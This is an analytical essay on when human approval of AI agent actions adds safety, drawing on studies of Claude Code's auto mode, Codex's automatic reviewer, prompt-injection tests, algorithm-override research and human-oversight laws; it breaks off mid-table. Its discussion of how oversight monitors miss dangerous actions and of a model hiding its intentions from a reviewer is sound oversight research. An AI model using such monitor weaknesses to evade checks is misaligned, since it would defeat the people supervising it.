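An approval rate alone doesn't show how much attention a reviewer pays. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a set of artificial test cases.

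The high rejection rate for plans shows that people don't approve everything. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A programmer knows what she wants to build and may have no opinion on which command the agent uses to search a folder. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since the agent hasn't started work, and often she may only want a small change.

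Other research suggests that many developers prefer to concentrate their supervision this way. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted agents to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin supervising when they configure the agent and plan the work, and continue as they verify the results.

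But an agent can run a bad command while carrying out a good plan. The programmer who asked Claude Code to tidy up her project could approve a sensible plan and still lose the only copy of her client's data if the agent deletes the wrong folder.

### Would people notice a dangerous command?

To find out how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

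Auto mode's reviewing model judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added only 0.6 percentage points.

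Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. But people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command.

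By a rough calculation, such approvals may achieve little. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 hides a dangerous command, and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. Someone who catches 13.6% of these commands spends about 100 hours answering prompts for each one they stop. If an automatic check as good as auto mode also screens every command, the person spends about 2,400 hours for each dangerous command they stop that the check missed. Saving a client's database could easily be worth 100 hours of work, but far fewer mistakes are serious enough to justify 2,400.

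### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Real users may catch more than 13.6%. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone, whereas a programmer working on her own project has reason to look harder. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. And the commands were clearly dangerous; people would presumably miss more commands whose danger was less obvious.

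The test also didn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. A fair comparison needs to include this, because a check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the result depends on which sessions the systems flagged. For example, if the systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the flagged cases of serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode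 sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them to justify a change to a product it sells, and it promoted auto mode by reporting that business customers who use the mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

An experiment by a researcher named Yan, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the finding about human reviewers. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Writing rules in advance worked worst, partly because participants often wrote rules telling the agent to ask them later.

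In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he objects that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and doubts that auto mode could protect users from every harmful software package.

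Anthropic commissioned another company to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Another reason to want it is that the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, no successes in 72 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

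Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a mistake does little damage even if it isn't caught. Anthropic's own advice to keep reviewing sensitive operations is compatible with the test, because someone who reviews one important change a week is in a different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session.

### What developers say about their own approvals

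Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checked each request said that doing so "really is exhausting."

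*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Approving actions this way was about as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

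Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

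In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of developers checked requests more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of access. People who keep control for safety should behave this way, while people attached to control itself might also want to approve harmless steps. About 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, though safety may have been their reason too.

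Supervising agents is also hard work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, very or extremely demanding. So someone who cares about control can still reasonably stop approving every step.

Some developers keep control by not using an agent. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed did this when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Avoiding an agent for these reasons looks much more like attachment to control, or like the pilots' wish to stay good at flying, than approving an agent's commands does. Records of agent use don't include these cases, because the developer never gives the agent the task.

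Both surveys rely on developers' own reports and on volunteers who may not be typical. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of their responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

### How defaults shape the record

When Anthropic measured auto-approval in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. The users who approved actions manually therefore included both people who wanted to approve each action and people who had never looked for an alternative. Suppose 30% of users want Manual mode, 30% want auto mode and 40% keep whichever is the default. With the same preferences, 70% would use Manual mode if it were the default, but only 30% would if auto mode were.

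Changing a setting takes some effort, so people who do it reveal more about what they want. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many users clearly found the prompts too frequent, but some may have wanted a less tiring way to keep control and found none that suited them.

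Such changes also affect the 97% approval rate, which counts only the prompts that people still see. It excludes users who bypass the checks, as well as routine commands that other users have allowed in advance. The remaining users are probably more cautious than average and the remaining commands less routine, which makes the low refusal rate more surprising.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except for people who had chosen a different setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. A fall in manual approval after that date won't show that people have become less attached to control. The share who switch back to Manual mode would be better evidence, though it would miss people who dislike the new default but never change it.

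Users of other companies' agents seem to react to approval prompts similarly. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users, frustrated by frequent requests, gave the agent full access or wrote rules that allowed far too much. OpenAI responded with its automatic reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, manual approval would have interrupted a person 720 times. The reviewer allowed 713 of those actions and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other 3.

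Most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI now runs this way, but the company's employees helped build the technology and know it unusually well. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

People now also hand over larger tasks, and several at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If each agent asks for approval every ten minutes, someone running three is interrupted every three or four minutes, and has to remember what each agent was doing before judging its request.

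## When does a human check make an automated system safer?

A human check makes an automated system safer if reviewers prevent more harm by stopping the machine's mistakes than they cause by overruling its correct decisions. In courts and hiring offices, people who overrule an algorithm usually make the results worse. But a minority do better than the algorithm, usually because they have information that isn't in the algorithm's data.

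### What one check is worth

Suppose a person reviews an action before it takes effect. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *c* the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and *L* the harm that a mistake does. The check then prevents *p* × *c* × *L* of harm on average. The reviewer also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct actions, and each wrong override does harm *H*. If the reviewer's time costs *t*, the check is worth

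*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H* − *t*

The table uses an invented example in which an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Each dangerous action would do $10,000 of damage, and each wrong override costs $50 in delay and extra work. A review takes five seconds, which costs 10 cents if the reviewer earns $72 an hour. The table's low catch rate is close to the 13.6% that human testers achieved in Anthropic's study, and its high rate is close to the automatic reviewer's 89%.

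| Dangerous actions caught | Correct actions wrongly overridden | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Cost of time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1% | $10,000 | $4,995 | $1,000 | +$4,005 |
| 1 of 10 | 3% | $10,000 | $14,985 | $1,000 | −$5,985 |
| 9 of 10 | 3% | $90,000 | $14,985 | $1,000 | +$74,015 |
| 9 of 10 | 20% | $90,000 | $99,900 | $1,000 | −$10,900 |

A reviewer who catches one dangerous action in ten does more harm than good once they override about 1.8% of the correct ones. For a reviewer who catches nine in ten, the threshold is about 17.8%, and the reviewer in the last row exceeds it.

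The same check also becomes less valuable as the machine improves. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the reviewer in the third row would prevent $9,000 of harm and cause about $15,000. Including the cost of their time, the net loss would be about $7,000, even though the reviewer is as good at the job as before.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Most experiments compare the performance of people with AI, people alone and sometimes the AI alone, without measuring these terms separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predates today's generative models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combinations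 did better where people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person often lowered performance where the AI alone was better.

Generative AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results from 420 newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included the AI alone, and in these the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The range of uncertainty is 0.18 to 0.52, so the gap hasn't clearly grown since 2024. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

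Most performance scores don't give extra weight to the rare mistakes that do the most damage, so these results don't show that safety checks fail. The reviewer in the third row of the table wrongly overrides about 300 correct actions and catches 9 dangerous ones. That lowers the share of actions handled correctly from 99.9% to about 97%, but saves $74,015. A person can therefore make a system safer while making it less accurate, provided the system's mistakes do far more harm than wrong overrides.

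Some people improve on the AI's work. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. On questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, people also did better with its help than they had alone. The paper attributes this to skill in questioning the AI and checking its errors. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and stronger models leave people less to correct.

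*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better on these cases if they had simply accepted its answers. This was a single trial with written cases, so it doesn't show how they would have done with real patients.

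Combining separate answers from people and AI may work better than asking one person to approve the AI's answer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. Humans and AI tend to make different errors, so combining their answers cancels out some of those errors. A person who sees the AI's answer before forming their own may repeat its error.

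### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges decide whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges there. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

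A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill, because people in jail can't miss court. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that group with the 80 the algorithm ranked as safest. The judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

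Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Random overrides catch mistakes and block correct decisions at the same rate, so *c* equals *f*. In the AI agent example, each random override would prevent $10 of expected harm and cause about $50.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the information in the algorithm's score much as their colleagues did, but made better use of information the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Limiting overrides to the skilled judges would be hard because they had about as much experience as the others, and the estimates for individual judges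 were generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

The result also depends on what judges are supposed to achieve. In this city, the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge may have several legitimate aims, so an override that leads to more reoffending isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Managers who override a hiring test

Managers who hire against a test's advice tend to get worse results too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers were free to make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one.

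The researchers mainly measured how long workers stayed, because staff turnover was expensive for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first several weeks in paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6–7% sooner.

Managers might make more exceptions when the green applicants are unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a manager had passed over, but who got a job there later, with the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 14% longer, and yellows about 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was less certain. The workers hired as exceptions didn't seem to make up for their shorter stays by being more productive, at least in the firms that recorded output.

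Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. They also warn that managers' judgement may help more in skilled jobs. Neither this study nor the one of judges tested current AI models, but both show what happens when people can freely overrule a prediction in their everyday work.

### Too little trust and too much

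Radiologists can misuse an AI's advice even when they take it seriously. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

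The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors by the radiologists, who gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient initially has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each raise that to 70% because of the same faint shadow on a scan. The AI's agreement adds no evidence, so the probability remains 70%. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

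The researchers conclude that unless training can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with the AI's help. The experiment used an algorithm from 2019 and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. A newer, better AI might change which cases should go to radiologists, but it wouldn't by itself stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

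AI support has worked well in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. However, the trial didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

Many other people trust machines too much and accept their output without checking it enough. This automation bias lowers *c*. Too little trust raises *f*, because people overrule correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. Sánchez reports that even physicians trained in how AI works followed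 wrong advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets' training may have helped, but they also differed from the public in other ways. The experiment didn't test whether either group would notice a problem the AI failed to mention.

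Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2026, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but explanations can also make people trust wrong advice more. Both can happen because an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI helps whenever the AI is right.

### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

People may get worse at catching a machine's mistakes if they stop practising the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they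 did without AI in the three months afterwards.

That is a large drop for such a short period, and loss of skill may not be the only reason. The patients in the two periods differed, and Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of the differences, but Zhou suspects that others remained. The study also didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports that the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. Since AI usually increases detection in trials, this may mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

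A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change.

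The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, however. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did only 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This evidence doesn't settle whether a few months of using AI weakens doctors' skills, and nobody yet knows the effect of using it for ten years.

Loss of skill matters most where people have to work without the machine or catch its errors. If a hospital's AI fails for a week, patients depend on what the doctors can still do alone. While the AI works, the loss matters less if doctors use it to find polyps and nobody expects them to notice the ones it misses.

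### What a useful check needs

To catch more mistakes without overruling more correct actions, a reviewer has to tell good actions from bad ones better than the machine did. The skilled judges and the radiologists with clinical histories had information the machine lacked, which helped them do this. The programmer in the earlier example has such information if she knows that a folder holds the only copy of a client's data. Someone who sees only the command on the screen knows no more than an automatic reviewer reading the same command. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same sources. In that case, the reviewer is least useful when the machine is wrong.

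A reviewer needs enough time to investigate. Five seconds may be enough to read a command, but not to find out what is in the folder. Spending two minutes on each of the 10,000 actions in the example would cost $24,000. That is still worthwhile if the reviewer catches nine dangerous actions and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones, but not if the reviewer catches only one dangerous action. The judges had little time to learn more about a defendant because they usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

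A reviewer needs the authority to stop a mistake, because noticing it doesn't prevent it. In EASA's study of airliner crews, the second pilot was valuable partly because either pilot could take over from the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against naming a manager as responsible for a system they don't understand and can't change.

**Feedback on both kinds of error.** The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from the exceptions they made. Judges may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never find out whether a detained one would have behaved well, which may encourage them to be too strict. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

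**A human check is more likely to help when mistakes are frequent enough to keep reviewers alert.** If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. An employer could add harmless test mistakes, as Anthropic did in its study, to give reviewers more to find and to measure how many they catch. The employer could estimate *f* by having someone else re-examine a sample of the overrides.

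A better way to save attention is to review fewer actions. Suppose an automatic filter picks out 100 of the 10,000 actions, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. A person then reviews each of the 100 for a full minute, catching 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly overriding 3% of the safe ones. This prevents $72,000 of harm, causes about $138 of harm through wrong overrides, and costs $120 in time. The net value is about $71,700, almost as much as the best result in the table, with one-hundredth of the reviews. The reviewer also sees a dangerous action about once in every 12 reviews, which makes it easier to stay alert.

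How much human review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system's doubtful answers were easier to identify.

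### Approving each step or stopping the system

Human approval comes before an action, so it can prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a thief. But every approval takes time, and the reviewer can get it wrong. Letting a person stop the system takes less time because they step in only when something looks wrong, though it works only if they notice in time.

If a person watching the system notices a share *d* of its mistakes, and stopping it at that point avoids a share *s* of the harm, the power to stop prevents

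*p* × *d* × *s* × *L*

per action. Suppose the agent in the example makes its 10 dangerous mistakes near the start of long tasks, and the harm builds up slowly. Someone who notices half of them in time to avoid 80% of the harm prevents 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $40,000. That is four times as much as a person who approves every step but catches only one dangerous action in ten. If the 10 mistakes are instant and irreversible, *s* is zero and the power to stop prevents nothing.

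Many systems already combine automation with human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people approve any action that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. It also recommends reviewing the system's overall results. This can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as wrongful refusals that affect one group more often, though by then some people have already been harmed.

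People tend to pay less attention over time when they watch a system that almost always works. Stopping a system can also do damage, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a project's files. Backups help with both problems and increase *s*, because they make more of the harm reversible even if the person watching was slow to notice it.

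## What reasons lie behind human-in-the-loop laws?

Lawmakers who require a human check usually say it protects safety or rights, and some also want to protect jobs. They seldom cite evidence that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Unions or professional bodies back some of these rules, which would preserve their members' work or authority.

### Europe's rules on AI and personal data

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. One duty is human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* describes as a way to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

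- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Most of this describes a human on the loop, since nobody has to approve each decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption doesn't depend on how accurate the system is, although a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

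These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in a package of changes called the digital omnibus. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. The European Commission had found that technical standards and guidance were missing and that countries were late appointing authorities to enforce the rules.

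The changes took effect on 27 July 2026. They did not change the wording of Article 14 but weakened a related duty, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Companies now have to take measures that help staff who work with AI understand it, but they no longer have to ensure that those staff understand it well enough. Overseers are therefore less certain to have the knowledge that Article 14 depends on.

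The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a different purpose. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in.

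This reason is mainly about accountability, so a bank is not exempt just because its software makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. The wider omnibus package would also amend the GDPR, but EU lawmakers were still negotiating that part when the AI changes took effect.

### Government agencies and health insurers

Canada's directive on automated decisions covers federal agencies. The 2021 version, as quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), requires human intervention in any decision likely to have a high or very high impact, and adds that "the final decision must be made by a human". The requirement depends on the size of the impact, not the system's error rate. That makes sense for safety if people catch mistakes, since bigger decisions do more harm when they go wrong. It also makes sense for accountability, because people have more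 reason to demand an explanation for a big decision.

California has a similar rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can make that judgement, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

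Patients have good reason to want such a rule, because being wrongly refused care can harm them and they may need a person to argue with. The rule also keeps an important decision in the hands of the profession that asked for the rule. It ensures that a qualified person decides, but it doesn't remove the insurer's incentive to refuse care, since refusing saves the insurer money whether software or a doctor on its payroll makes the decision.

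### A driver in the driverless truck

Concern for jobs is more explicit in American bills on driverless vehicles. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, sponsored the 2023 bill. Supporters of that bill cited both safety and jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023).

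Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. He explained the second veto in *AB 2286 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), noting that 35 jurisdictions already allowed tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that state regulators were drafting rules for them. He didn't cite crash data either, and the fact that other states allow these tests doesn't show that they are safe.

A third bill, AB 33, would have required an operator in any autonomous vehicle that delivers goods to homes or businesses. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 33 (Autonomous Vehicles 2024)* (2024), mention both "unforeseen errors and failures" and the livelihoods of thousands of drivers, but give no data on either. Yet the bill's author, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, told a committee that the issue was "all about public safety", according to a transcript from CalMatters.

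*Autonomous vehicles* (2025), from the California Senate Committee on Transportation, contains the best safety evidence on AB 33. Companies had filed 824 collision reports for autonomous vehicles by early June 2025, none involving a death. Regulators don't sort these reports by severity. Without mileage or a comparison with human drivers, the total is weak evidence on whether an operator would improve safety.

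The industry's association objected that AB 33 would let a driverless car carry people but not goods, which it took as proof that the bill wasn't about safety. Aguiar-Curry answered that deliveries would put many more autonomous vehicles on neighbourhood streets. That could increase total crashes, but a car carrying groceries is no more dangerous to a pedestrian than one carrying a passenger. Protecting delivery jobs explains the distinction better, especially as the Teamsters and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) lists the bill as inactive since September 2025.

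Colorado lawmakers voted 59–4 and 27–8 in May 2026 to require a person with a commercial driving licence in the cab of heavy driverless trucks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill, as he had a similar one the year before. The Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026) reports that his office had offered to accept the rule for riskier vehicles, such as school buses and those carrying hazardous materials, but that the offer was rejected. Polis wrote that the full rule could hold back innovation that would improve safety.

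The Teamsters, the AFL-CIO labour federation and a climate jobs group supported the Colorado bill at a Senate hearing. The State Patrol, the state's transport department and the industry opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026). The State Patrol's opposition counts against the safety argument because its officers police the highways, but they may have had other objections, such as the work of enforcing the rule.

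In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that allow driverless trucks, contrary to the legislature's position. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, reports that the Teamsters asked a court in August to block the rules, calling them "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs.

The union emphasizes jobs on some occasions and safety on others. In June 2025, a Teamsters (2025) press release quoted a local leader in Massachusetts who accused driverless-car companies of trying to "get rich by destroying the livelihoods of millions of workers". That October, when Boston was considering whether to require a human operator for robotaxis, another Teamsters (2025) release featured a paramedic who feared that stalled cars would block ambulances. Both concerns may be sincere. The companies have an equally plain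 interest, since a truck that needs a licensed driver on board saves little on wages. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that they too appeal to safety, saying that driverless trucks can save lives.

### Sorting the reasons

Public reassurance is the hardest reason to find in writing, because a rule reassures people less if lawmakers admit that is its purpose. It is easier to see in how agencies defend their software. Green cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. When people worried that the algorithm would determine the outcome, the county stressed that supervisors kept "full discretion".

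| Reason | Where it appears | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Article 14 of the AI Act; the California and Colorado vehicle bills | Minimising risks to health and safety; a person ready to intervene |
| Accountability and dignity | Article 22 of the GDPR; Article 14; Canada's directive; California's insurance law | A right to contest a decision; protection of fundamental rights; a qualified human who decides |
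| Protection of jobs | California's AB 33; Boston's robotaxi proposal | Findings about drivers' livelihoods; a study of effects on employment |
| Public reassurance | Allegheny County's guidance for its screening algorithm | A promise that staff can overrule the algorithm |

The table has no row for attachment to control, because a law limits what other people may do and lawmakers need reasons that those people might accept. Enjoying driving is a good reason to keep a steering wheel in your own car, but a poor reason to make a freight company pay someone to sit in its self-driving truck.

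These laws also give control to someone other than the public they are meant to protect. An applicant who gets a human decision from a bank still doesn't make that decision. The applicant may want a person to decide for its own sake, and lawmakers can describe that wish as a matter of dignity. Someone who feels degraded when software judges them, even accurate software with a fair appeals process, wants something close to what patients want when they value having a doctor in charge for its own sake.

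### What would give attachment away?

Lawmakers who cared only about safety would say what evidence justifies the human check, drop the check if the machine did better alone, and require the overseer to be good at catching mistakes. The European and American rules meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Rule | If the machine does better alone | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
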